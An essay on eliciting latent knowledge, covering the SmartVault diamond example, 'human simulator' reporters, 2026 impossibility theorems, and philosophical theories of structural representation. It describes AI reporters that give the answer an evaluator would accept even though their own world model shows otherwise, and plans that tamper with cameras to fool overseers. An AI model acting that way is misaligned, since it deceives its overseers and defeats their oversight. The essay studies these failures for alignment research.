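# Structural resemblance as a test of whether an AI reports what its world model says

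## Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that its trainers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem at the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Training can reward true answers only where humans already know the truth. A system that does well on those questions may have learned to report its own picture of the world or to work out what a human would believe. These two procedures give different answers to the questions humans most need answered. Some philosophical theories of meaning hold that an internal state stands for a thing because the two share a structure. Such a theory might offer a way to tell the procedures apart by examining the system's internal states.

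### The diamond and the camera

The standard example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many sensors and actuators, because no human knows how to work them well enough to stop a skilled thief. The people in charge watch through a camera. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

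That search selects plans that produce good footage, whether or not the diamond is safe. A plan that lets the thief leave with the diamond and puts a convincing fake on the pedestal scores as well as one that protects the diamond, and so does a plan that feeds the camera a false picture. These are tampered cases, in which what a human would conclude from the sensors is false. Extra cameras help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways around the cameras.

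In a tampered case, the predictor still forecasts the footage correctly, even though the footage no longer shows the room. It probably couldn't do this unless something inside it represented the tampering. An internal quantity that represents a feature of the world is called a world-model variable. Developers hope to access this information by attaching a reporter, a further part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer were "no", an operator could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

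Humans can label only the easy cases for the reporter's training data, because the hard ones fool them. In the easy cases, a weak AI runs the vault, its plans are simple enough for a person to follow, and any tampering with the sensors is clumsy. Humans answer questions about these episodes with confidence, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope it will keep answering truthfully when a much stronger AI controls the actuators.

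To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose, as a simplification, that the predictor and humans both reason with Bayes nets but use different variables. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, so that fixing some variables gives probabilities for the rest. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

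A direct translator answers by reading the predictor's variable for the fact the question is about. Here it would go through the positions, find the diamond, and convert the result into the human's terms. A human simulator takes from the predictor only the evidence the human sees, which is the actions and the footage, and answers with what a human would conclude from it. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as translating the observations correctly and filling in everything behind them as a person would.

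The Center's later *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator answers that the diamond is on its pedestal in both worlds, because the footage is the same. The direct translator answers that the diamond is there in the first world and gone in the second.

The human is always right in the training set, so the human simulator and the direct translator both give the human's answer to every question there. They therefore reach the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Mistakes by the labellers would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the mistaken labels while the direct translator would be penalised for giving the true answers.

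### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

A regulariser, a penalty added to the loss, could count against complicated reporters, but this would favour the translator only if it were simpler than the simulator. It might be, since the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the translator needs only a rule for each human concept. Christiano and colleagues argue, however, that the translator's complexity can keep rising as the predictor grows, while the simulator's depends only on the human's model. If the predictor represents the world as low-level physics, a rule for counting the people in a room has to define atoms in terms of fields, then molecules, then rigid bodies, and every added layer makes the rule longer. On their argument, imitating the human is the simpler function past some size of predictor. They grant that the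 physics example is not realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because a translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set on which this advantage would be decisive. They found more trouble with a related idea, which penalises the reporter for waiting on late stages of the predictor's computation. This idea relies on the predictor working out what happened to the diamond before it works out what the camera shows. But sometimes what the human will believe is settled before the diamond's fate is. For example, a robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and plan to steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged,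 a reporter can tell that the human will think the diamond is safe, and answer accordingly without waiting for the predictor to work out whether the theft happens.

The method is adversarial, so a training strategy fails as soon as someone describes one coherent case that defeats it, however unlikely. The arguments therefore show that the basic recipe does not guarantee a translator, but they do not show that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, usually finds the simulator. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a solution covering the worst case exists.

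### More than one kind of simulator

Better labels can rule out some reporters that imitate humans, but they don't guarantee that training produces a translator. If a person operated the vault, tried to fool other people, and then labeled the episode from their own knowledge, a reporter that copied an ordinary observer would get some training questions wrong. But a reporter that used the human's concepts more thoroughly than any human, checking every software flaw a person could think of, would catch the operator's tricks and match the labels. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Giving the human AI assistants would help them detect more attacks, but a reporter could imitate the assisted human too. The Alignment Research Center has said that by "human simulator" it means a model of the limit of this process, in which AI helps humans train further AI,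 and so on.

The name "human simulator" also misleads by suggesting a system that is trying to please. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* disputes that reading. It describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that does its own reasoning instead of drawing on the predictor. Such a reporter may not be trying to look good to anyone. It fails on hard questions because it was never trained to answer them and doesn't use the superhuman knowledge in the predictor that it would need. Developers therefore want training to produce a reporter with the right structure, since the right objective would not be enough.

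*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the distinction and proposes conditioning a language model during training on the quality of oversight, so that developers can later request the answers an ideal evaluator would accept. The Alignment Research Center had received a similar proposal among its prize entries. It worried that a model trained on evaluators of varying quality might learn how labels change with quality, then behave badly at a level no real evaluator had reached. This objection does not settle how well the method will work in practice, but it concerns the same gap between the best available evaluator's judgment and the truth.

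### The theorems of 2026

For more than four years the argument rested on examples like these, until Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated it formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. Most nodes represent facts about the environment, but one represents the agent's decision (here, its answer to a question) and another represents the utility (the score that training rewards). An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable when it answers.

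Their running example is an AI that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers do not observe it, so it is latent for them. The diagram therefore cannot have an arrow from sunshine to the utility, because the developers cannot score an answer directly against a fact they do not observe. A variable can be latent for the developers even when they receive the same data as the AI. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive the same laser-ranging feed, but only the drone can make out the shapes in it.

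A change in circumstances, such as reports from a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge, counts as a new distribution over some of the variables. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its answers earn the highest possible expected utility on each of them. Friedl and colleagues then add a node E for the evaluator, which judges each answer by its own best guess at the truth. They define an evaluation simulator as an agent that always gives the answer E believes, which generalises the human simulator to any source of feedback. An honest agent gives the answer that its own world model makes most probable.

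Theorem 5.1 deals with evaluators who err during training in a way the agent can learn. Let *o* be everything the agent observes when it faces a question about a variable Y. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in some training distribution,

argmax P(E = y | *o*) ≠ argmax P(Y = y | *o*),

where "argmax" picks out the value *y* with the highest probability. In words, the verdict the agent should expect differs from the truth the agent should expect. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, and is the evaluation simulator. The proof is short, because training pays for agreement with E and a robustly capable agent by definition collects the highest pay. What makes the result more than a restatement is a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, on which an agent that approaches full capability must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. The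 agent's own model therefore favours the true answer while the agent gives the other one. Random slips, which no agent could predict, need not have this effect. The theorem also inherits restrictions from Richens and Everitt: it holds for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single utility, in which the answer affects nothing except the score.

Theorem 5.2 instead assumes that the evaluator is right throughout training and wrong in at least one situation outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may still output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two utilities. The first rewards giving the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, and the second rewards giving the evaluator's answer, E. While the evaluator is right, the two have the same best policies, so an agent that pursues agreement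 with E does as well in training as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the AI may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion. Code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice would show which, but by assumption the training set contains none.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Real training procedures favour some functions over others, and the theorem would not apply to a developer who knew that a procedure favoured translators. The theorem also doesn't assign a probability to the bad outcome. The "impossibility" in the title is therefore compatible with Christiano's even odds, because he and his colleagues were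 looking for regularisers, meaning strategies that are not indifferent.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model and the true model of the environment contain the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This leaves out the case where an AI understands the world through unfamiliar concepts, although *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, named the mapping between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty. The assumption makes the theorem stronger, because the ambiguity remains even when human and machine share every concept. But with shared variables, translation only requires looking up a value, so the theorem doesn't support the earlier argument that translation may be the more complicated function.

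The two simulators also fail in different ways. Friedl and colleagues treat the evaluation simulator as an agent with an accurate model and the wrong goal, while the forum post treats the human simulator as a reporter that never consults the accurate model. Their answers can be identical, and the true value is present in both systems, but only in the evaluation simulator does the part that chooses the answer use it.

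### What to look for inside

If behaviour in training cannot distinguish the reporters, developers can add an assumption about which functions training is more likely to produce, or they can examine how the reporter arrives at its answers. Information beyond behaviour seemed necessary to Christiano and colleagues, and the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to use it. The Center received 197 proposals and found a counterexample to each of the main families.

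Several of these proposals were meant to identify the translator by an internal or statistical feature. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator's answers depend on the footage alone. A bad reporter can pass by using the internal state as a random seed to pick among stories that fit the footage. Another was to search the reporter for machinery resembling a known model of human judgement, but a sufficiently scrambled simulator would hide that machinery. A more ambitious proposal used the reporter to define interventions. It would change the predictor's state just enough to flip one answer, rerun the later computation, and test whether the other answers change sensibly. The counterexample is a reporter that checks some fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. When it finds them, it treats the interference as a coded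 instruction and simulates what a human would say if the flipped answer were true.

In each case the bad reporter depends on the predictor's internals, or can be made to look as if it does, without treating any variable there as standing for the diamond. The proposals lack an account of what it means to treat a variable that way. Christiano and colleagues came close to giving one in an appendix on what they meant by "knowledge". Their informal criteria include that some feature of the AI's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation causes the AI's lower loss. They gave no formal definition and said they did not know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary system.

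Philosophers study the same question in psychosemantics, the theory of what gives a mental state its content. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if we had a complete theory of this kind, and knew an AI's full computational state and the relevant facts about its surroundings, we should in principle be able to work out what the system believes. No complete theory exists, though Chalmers thinks partial ones are likely to be possible. Most candidates rely on information, use, or both. According to an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to a use principle, it represents what it steers later processing and behaviour towards.

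Correlation on the training questions can't distinguish the two reporters. In those questions, the diamond is in the vault exactly when a human would believe it is, so a variable that tracks one also tracks the other. Looking at how variables are used is more promising, because the reporters differ in which variables they draw on and what they do with them, but "use" alone leaves unclear what an investigator should measure. Theories that ground meaning in similarity of structure are more specific. Under these theories, an investigator would check whether the relations among a whole set of internal variables mirror the relations among the vault, the camera and the diamond, or those among the steps by which a person watching the footage would reach a conclusion.

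## Meaning from similarity of structure: Cummins, and O'Brien and Opie

To find out whether the relations among a predictor's variables mirror the relations in the vault, an investigator needs an exact definition of mirroring. Philosophers begin with vehicles, the physical or computational states that may turn out to carry meaning, described without assuming that they carry any. In a neural network, a vehicle might be the activity of a single unit or a pattern across many units. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a structural correspondence between a relation V on some vehicles and a relation H on some things in the world. The correspondence exists if some function *f* maps the vehicles onto the things and, for all vehicles *a* and *b*,

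V(*a*, *b*) if and only if H(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

The function assigns each vehicle exactly one thing, and every thing is assigned to at least one vehicle. Two vehicles stand in the relation V exactly when the things assigned to them stand in the relation H. On a road map, for instance, V might be "is printed above" and H "lies north of". The condition has to hold in both directions, because if V only had to guarantee H, a set of vehicles among which V never held would meet it however the things were related.

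When no two vehicles correspond to the same thing, the correspondence is an isomorphism, and the two structures have the same number of members arranged in the same pattern. A homomorphism allows several vehicles to correspond to the same thing. Shea requires only a homomorphism, so that a system can have two internal states for one place.

A vehicle does not have to look like the thing it maps to. A portrait shares colours and shapes with its sitter, and philosophers call such shared properties first-order resemblance. This is a poor model for minds, since nothing in the brain turns round and red when a person thinks of a tomato. O'Brien (2015), in *How Does Mind Matter?*, answers this old objection with second-order resemblance, in which the relations among the vehicles match the relations among the things. For example, four voltages can mirror four temperatures, without being hot themselves,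 if a higher voltage always goes with a higher temperature.

### Four units and four rooms

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of relations. Suppose the vault has four rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from the door, and a network has four units, P, Q, R and S, with activity levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the units with the rooms one to one.

One of these pairings matches P with room 3, Q with room 1, R with room 4 and S with room 2. Let H be the relation "next door to", which holds between rooms 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Let V be the relation that holds only between Q and S, S and P, and P and R. V holds between two units exactly when their rooms are next door to each other, so the pairing is a structural correspondence. The same method works for the other 23 pairings, because it defines V from the pairing.

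The result changes if the investigator must choose a relation among the units beforehand. Let V be "one step apart in activity", which holds between P and Q, Q and R, and R and S. The end units, P and S, have one neighbour each, so they must go with the end rooms. P's room then determines the others, so there are two possible pairings, one the reverse of the other. If H is "further from the door than" and V is "more active than", only one pairing is possible, because the most active unit must go with the furthest room, the next most active with the next furthest, and so on.

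| Relation among the rooms | Relation among the units | Pairings that work |
|---|---|---|
| Next door to | Any relation, chosen to suit the pairing | 24 |
| Next door to | One step apart in activity | 2 |
| Further from the door than | More active than | 1 |

A fifth unit with the same activity as S would also map to room 4 under the ordering relation. The correspondence would then be a homomorphism, with both units standing for the same room.

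### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in a criticism of Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in 1927 that perception gives us knowledge only of the unperceived world's structure. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Any collection with the right number of members has some system of relations with whatever structure one likes. So if we learn only that the world has a certain structure under some relation or other, we learn only how many things it contains.

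If structural similarity under some relation were enough for meaning, the four units would represent the four rooms in every order, as well as the four seasons and the four card suits. In Shea's example, the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India, yet the Survey of India still took enormous labour. A version of this problem arises for neural networks when an investigator may use arbitrarily complicated mappings from their internal states to variables.

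Newman thought that excluding relations someone has made up by listing pairs was too weak a defence. He took four objects named *a*, α, β and γ, and a made-up relation that holds only between *a* and each of the others. The same pairs also stand in a relation that nobody defined by listing them, "denoted by letters of different alphabets". The defender then has to say that some relations are important and others trivial, but Newman thought no one could do this knowing only which pairs each relation holds between.

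That last step depends on the observer being like Russell's, with no access to the relations among unperceived things. Someone studying an AI system is better off, because they can measure which units affect which others and already know what it is for one room to be further from a door than another. Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that even for Russell's observer, Newman's charge of triviality does not show that claims about structure are uninformative. But a theory of meaning must also explain why a vehicle stands for one thing when it corresponds to many, and this requires a principled reason for preferring some relations to others.

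### Cummins: what a representation fits and what it is for

The philosopher Robert Cummins accepts that a representation fits many things and uses a separate notion to specify which of them matters on a given occasion. He reaches this view in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) by asking what it is for a mind to make a mistake. His main example is a chess machine that stores a position as a table with an entry for each square. While planning an endgame, the machine evaluates a sequence of moves and should build a table for the position they would lead to. It instead builds one for a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so rejects a move because of a stalemate that would not have occurred.

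The table's target is the position that the machine needed to represent, and its content is the position that it actually fits. Error is a mismatch between the two, and it is possible only because different facts determine each. For Cummins, isomorphism determines content, so the table represents the stalemate because its entries have the same pattern as the pieces in that position. The target depends on the function of the slot that the table fills. For example, a program might treat whatever table is stored in the variable CURRENT_POSITION as the current position. Cummins calls a mechanism that fills such a slot an "intender", although the machine need not consciously intend anything.

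The same table can therefore be right in one slot and wrong in another. Pavlov's dog, trained to expect food when a bell rings, represents food when it hears the bell. This is not an error if the slot is for the stimulus the dog expects next, but it would be an error if the slot were for the current sound. Error in this sense also differs from falsehood. A person working through a proof by contradiction needs to represent a false supposition, and representing a truth instead would be an error.

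Cummins ties a representation's target to the system's design. The target is what the design assumes the rest of the system will find in the representation's slot. He rejects the view that the target is whatever the system would have to represent in order to succeed, because a system can succeed by luck. The chess machine might misjudge the consequences of a move, reject the move for that reason, and win.

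The theory can be illustrated with a toy car that has no view of the maze it drives through. The car carries a card with a slot cut along its length. As the car moves, cogs on the rear axle pull the card past a pin that rides in the slot and steers the wheels, to the right where the slot lies right of centre and to the left where it lies left. If the car starts in a maze whose bends match the slot, it reaches the other end without hitting the sides, and the match explains why. If the card were cut for a different maze, its target would still be the maze in front of the car, but its content would be the other maze, and the car would soon hit a wall.

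For Cummins, the card matches its maze whether or not anyone ever puts it in a car. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, therefore classes Cummins's theory as one that bases content on a representation's form rather than its use. Cummins and several colleagues later argued in *Representation and unexploited content* (2006) that a representation can have content that the system containing it cannot yet exploit. For example, the slot in the card has a definite number of left turns, although nothing in the car counts them. If the car later learned to count them, it would be discovering something that was already in the card.

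This combination of content and target answers only part of Newman's objection. A representation fits endlessly many things, and the target narrows the question to whether it fits the thing it is for. But answering that question still requires a mapping, as Ruth Millikan, whose own theory derives content from biological function, argued in her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. An object can match a target under one rule of projection but not under another, so fixing the target does not settle whether the representation is correct.

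In the four-room example, suppose a network marks unit S to represent where the diamond is, and the target is the diamond's place in the row. If "more active than" stands for "further from the door than", S maps to room 4. If "less active than" stands for that relation instead, S maps to room 1. Both mappings are exact. Similarly, if the car's card is turned over, it still corresponds to the maze under a rule that swaps left and right, but the car steers the wrong way at the first bend. Millikan objects that a representation could then count as correct even though the system using it breaks down.

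Millikan's remedy is to determine the rule by asking how the part of the system that uses the representation is built to read it. She also locates the structure in relations among the possible representations in a scheme, whereas Cummins looks mainly at the parts within one representation, such as the squares in the table. For example, a honeybee's dance gives the direction of nectar, and rotating the dance by 20 degrees changes the indicated direction by 20 degrees. A single dance may have little inner structure, but it has a definite place in the range of possible dances.

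### O'Brien and Opie: resemblance with a user

O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, also compare whole systems. On their account, a vehicle stands for an object because it belongs to a system of vehicles whose relations preserve relations in a system of objects. Unit S stands for room 4 because of its relations to P, Q and R. The match can be partial, so it need not be an isomorphism. The relations among vehicles are physical, such as differences in activity or shape.

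They also hold that representation involves a vehicle, an object and an interpretation by a user, an analysis O'Brien takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. When the vehicle is a road sign or a photograph, interpretation consists of the thoughts it prompts in someone who sees it. This account cannot work for vehicles inside a mind, because it would explain thought by appeal to further thought. Thoughts about an object change how a person is disposed to behave towards it, and O'Brien proposes that vehicles in the brain can have this effect directly. Interpreting an inner vehicle is then a change in the user's behavioural dispositions towards the object.

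O'Brien illustrates the theory with a thermostat. A strip made of two metals bends as the air cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the furnace. Causal theories of meaning hold that the strip represents temperature because temperature causes its bending. O'Brien argues that resemblance explains why the thermostat works, since differences in the strip's curvature mirror differences in temperature and the curvature closes the switch. If the curvature matched the temperature without being caused by it, the furnace would still come on at the right times. If the air heated the strip without changing its shape, the causal link would remain but the thermostat would not work.

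Including a user also answers some objections to resemblance that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in the 1960s. A thing resembles itself perfectly but rarely represents itself. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington represents the Duke, but the Duke doesn't represent the portrait, though he resembles it just as much. Cars from the same assembly line closely resemble one another without representing one another. O'Brien agrees that resemblance is not enough. Representation also requires someone or something to use one thing to guide its dealings with the other, and nobody uses the Duke to find out about the portrait.

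This gives O'Brien and Opie a fuller reply to Newman than Cummins has. A relation that someone makes up by listing pairs of units has no physical effect beyond the effects of the units, so it could not explain a system's behaviour. The user's behaviour also helps to choose the mapping. If a robot walks further along the corridor the more active the marked unit is, then "more active than" goes with "further from the door than", ruling out the reversed reading. But meaning now depends partly on use, which Cummins wanted to keep out of content.

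The reply works less well when two candidate objects vary together in every ordinary case. The strip's curvature mirrors the temperature of the air, but it mirrors the strip's own temperature even more exactly. In an ordinary room the two temperatures are nearly equal, and turning on the furnace raises both. If someone held a lamp to the strip, it would become warmer than the air, and the furnace would respond to the strip's temperature. It is natural to say that the thermostat then misrepresents the air temperature, but the resemblance and the switching behaviour also allow us to say that it correctly represents the strip's. People install thermostats to control air temperature, which is the reason to favour the first description.

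### The vault, and the vault as a human believes it to be

This problem is harder in the case of the two reporters. The human simulator works out a person's beliefs about the vault, such as that its rooms are in a row, that the diamond is in one of them, and that a thief must pass through the first room to reach the second. These beliefs would be useless if they did not share much of the vault's structure. The simulator's variables therefore share structure with the vault as well as with the beliefs, and so do the predictor's variables, which the direct translator reads. If a representation represents everything it is isomorphic to, as Millikan reads Cummins, then each set of variables represents both the vault and the beliefs, to the extent that the match is exact.

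Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat structural match as one of five conditions on mental representation and argue that language models meet it. They cite studies in which a model's internal states for colours and for directions have the kind of structure these theories require. But such a model learns from text. If people describe orange as lying between red and yellow, an arrangement of internal states that mirrors the colours will also mirror what people write about them. The match is therefore good evidence that the model has learned a structure, but weaker evidence about whether that structure belongs to the colours or to the writing about them.

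The vault and the beliefs about it do not share all their structure. What happens to the diamond affects the footage, and the footage affects what the person believes. If an investigator included the footage and required the mapping to preserve the relation "depends on", a variable for the belief could not be mapped onto the diamond. Including the footage is therefore a promising way to tell the reporters' variables apart, but it may not work, because a predictor need not compute things in the order they are caused. It may estimate the diamond's position from earlier footage, just as a simulator computes the person's belief from footage.

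A wider structure also leaves a problem with the reporter's answer itself. The answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is "yes" or "no", and one bit has hardly any structure to match. Millikan quotes Cummins on simple detectors, which merely light up when their target is present. Cummins thinks that any content that stays constant when such a detector is moved between uses is "disappearingly small", and that the target supplies the rest. A reporter's "yes" is very like a detector lighting up, so on this theory almost everything that makes it an answer about the diamond has to come from its target.

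Looking at many answers together, as Millikan's emphasis on whole schemes would suggest, gives an investigator more structure to examine. A simulator that answers a hundred questions about a tampered vault will describe a consistent scene, with the door shut, the thief outside and the diamond on its pedestal. These answers fit a possible vault very well, but many are false of the actual one. If the actual vault is their target, they are in error, like the table for the wrong chess position, but if the target is the vault as a human believes it to be, they are all correct in Cummins's sense.

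### What fixes the target of a trained reporter's answer

Wording cannot determine the reporter's target, even if the developers label its output "diamond present" or the reporter produces whole sentences about the diamond. Cummins considers a representation whose content is that its own target is the Eiffel Tower, and points out that this content does not affect what the target is. A part of the mind that interprets sentences could produce that representation, and the representation's target would be the meaning of the sentence just received. Similarly, a simulator's sentences about the diamond could come from a mechanism whose function is to represent what a person believes.

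In a hand-written chess program, the design determines the target, because a programmer wrote the code that looks up the current position. In a trained network, nobody wrote the code that fills the slot or assigned it a function. The developers chose the architecture, the questions and the labels, and gradient descent set the weights. The reader of the reporter's answer is usually a human operator, who will reject a plan if the answer is "no". If the operator counts as part of the system, the target would be the diamond, since the operator consults the reporter to protect it, and the simulator's answer in a tampered case would be an error. O'Brien and Opie's theory gives the same verdict if the operator is the user, because the operator's dispositions towards the diamond change with the answer.

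This agrees with what most people would say about the simulator, but it doesn't help the developers find out which reporter they have. The operator uses both reporters in the same way and for the same purpose, so both have the same target. The simulator fails the theory's standard of correctness, but applying that standard to an answer requires knowing where the diamond is.

The target might instead come from training. Millikan describes Cummins as relying on a naturalistic account of function, such as one on which natural selection gives a mechanism its function. Feedback during training could play the same role. But the diamond's position and the human's belief about it agree throughout training, and if anything training favours the belief as the target, because the feedback depends on the diamond only through a human's verdict. If the target is whatever the feedback depends on most directly,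 the simulator hits it in tampered cases and the direct translator misses. One could reply that the verdicts served as evidence of the diamond's position, and that the answer's function is to match that position. Cummins's appeal to function is compatible with either view, and choosing between them requires a more specific theory of function.

A target that distinguished the reporters would have to come from the slots inside them. Suppose the predictor has a variable for the diamond's position, and its later stages use the value to work out what a thief can carry off and what an untampered camera will show. Those stages are set up to find the diamond's position there, just as a chess program is set up to find the current position in a variable of that name. A simulator's variable for the person's belief, by contrast, gets its value from the footage, and only the answer depends on it. On Cummins's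 theory, these differences bear on what each variable is for but not on its content. For Shea they bear on content too, because he requires that the system's processing use the correspondence.

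## Shea's requirement that the correspondence be used

For Shea, a structural correspondence fixes content only where it helps to explain a system's success, so the theory needs an account of what the system succeeds at. Shea calls these outcomes task functions. A task function is an outcome that some process has stabilised and that the system produces robustly, meaning from many starting points and despite disturbances. An outcome can be stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback, its contribution to an organism's survival, or a designer's intentions. If a rat once found food in a corner of an arena and now reaches that corner from wherever it starts, reaching the corner is one of its task functions.

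Shea calls a correspondence between a relation V on vehicles and a relation H on things in the world exploitable if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and H and the things it relates are significant to the system. An exploitable correspondence fixes content if it also plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. In that case, when V holds between two vehicles, they represent that H holds between the corresponding things.

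### Place cells and routes

Shea's main example is place cells in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. One might fire in the top right corner of an arena and another halfway down the left side. A rat could use the first cell alone to learn that pulling a lever in that corner brings food. It would then be relying on the correlation between the cell and the corner, not on the cell's relations to other cells. Place cells are also not arranged in the brain in the order of the places they respond to, so their discovery did not by itself show that rats have a map.

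Later recordings gave evidence for a map. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and while a rat rests or sleeps they fire in sequences that trace routes through the arena. Some sequences repeat routes the rat has taken, and others trace a route it is about to take towards a place where it has eaten or has seen food. Shea supposes that the rat plans by running through several sequences that end at the food and following the shortest, although in most models the search spreads across all the cells at once. On this account, the rat uses co-activation as a proxy for distance. V is the tendency of two cells to activate one another, H is the closeness of two places, and the rat finds short routes because the two relations match.

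Later processing is sensitive to V if V causally affects it. Place cells also have colours and positions in the tissue, which correspond to the arena under some mapping, but no later stage of processing responds to them. The sensitivity is systematic if V has the same kind of effect wherever it holds. For example, the planning process should treat any two cells that activate one another as one step of a route. If V comes in degrees, such as a delay of 1, 2 or 3 milliseconds between two cells, the effects should vary regularly with the delay.

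V must also exist independently of the system's responses to the vehicles. Suppose a system looks up its reaction to each vehicle in a table. An investigator could define a relation that holds between two vehicles whenever the system reacts to them similarly, and this relation might correspond to something outside the system. The psychologist Randy Gallistel allowed correspondences that exist only through such an "interpretive code". Shea excludes them, because otherwise arbitrary relations among vehicles would count again, and the system would not be drawing on any structure that was already there.

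Newman doubted that anyone could give a principled reason for treating some relations as important and others as trivial. On Shea's theory, the system determines which relations matter. Among vehicles, they are the ones its processing responds to, and in the world, they are the ones its tasks depend on. The Survey of India's maps were useful, unlike the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, because separation on paper, which people readily respond to, matched distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

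### What "unmediated" excludes

Many things vary together, so several correspondences may seem to explain the same success. Shea introduces the idea of an unmediated explanation with a toy machine that moves along a workbench until it reaches a power source. One internal component, *r*, varies with the machine's position on the bench, and another, *t*, varies with the position of the power source. The machine sets its speed by the difference between *r* and *t*, so it stops when it arrives.

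Now suppose that light falls on the bench from one side and gets dimmer along its length. Then *r* also varies with the brightness where the machine is, and *t* with the brightness at the power source. An investigator could explain why the machine reaches the power source by saying that it compares these two brightnesses, but only by adding that, on this bench, places with the same brightness are in the same position. The brightness explanation is therefore mediated, because it depends on a further correlation between brightness and something else that matters to the task. The position explanation needs no such addition, so *r* represents the machine's position.

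The strongest correlation need not determine content. The value of *r* may follow the machine's sensor activity more closely than it follows position, but the sensor activity helps only because it correlates with position. Shea applies the same reasoning to structure. Even if co-activation among place cells had matched differences in light intensity more accurately than distances, distance would be the better candidate for what the cells represent, because distances and the location of food explain how a rat gets to food by a short route. Light could explain this only through its correlation with them.

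A standard example about frogs shows how this leaves room for error. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when something small and dark moves past, and their firing makes the frog shoot out its tongue. A pellet on a wire sets them off just as a fly does. But being small and dark does not make something nutritious, so an explanation of how this behavior feeds the frog has to add that the small dark things are usually flies. On Shea's theory, the cells therefore represent flies or something close to that, though the theory does not settle whether the content is the biological category or "flying nutritious object". A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, even though it cannot tell pellets from flies. Similarly, a predictor's variable could represent the diamond even if a good enough fake would set it off.

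An unmediated explanation can still have many steps. It has to show how the vehicles carry out an algorithm, in which different vehicles usually do different jobs. In the toy machine, one component tracks the machine's position, another tracks the power source's position, and a third tracks the distance between them. An explanation that treated all three as tracking the distance would miss how the machine calculates it.

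### Correspondences that nothing uses

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. By listing pairs of calls, we can define a relation among them that matches this order, so the calls correspond structurally to the heights. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the other two. Shea concludes that the monkeys exploit three separate correlations and that the relation among the calls represents nothing.

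The honeybee's dance is a harder case because its structure is obvious and not contrived. Millikan used it to show that a representation can get its content from its place in a scheme of possible representations. Shea agrees that the scheme is organised and that this is useful, because bees can respond correctly to an angle that no bee has danced before, and a slightly wrong dance still sends them in roughly the right direction. The system's reliability depends on the relations between dances. But on the standard description, a bee deciding where to fly does not take the relation between two dances as an input, so its processing does not use that relation in the way that a rat's planning uses co-activation.

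The parts of a structural representation have to work together in a single episode of behaviour, but they need not be active at the same moment. Place cells meet this requirement even though they fire one after another. Bee dances do not, because different dances belong to different foraging trips.

Whether Cummins's toy car meets the requirement depends on how the card is kept matched to the car's position in the maze. In his design, the car only needs to start with the pin at the right point on the card. From then on, it uses distances along the card as a stand-in for distances along the maze. If a sensor instead constantly detected the car's location and set the card to match, the card would still mirror the maze and the car could take the same path. But Shea holds that the car would no longer be exploiting the correspondence between distances on the card and distances on the ground. An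 investigator could not tell which design the car had by watching its path.

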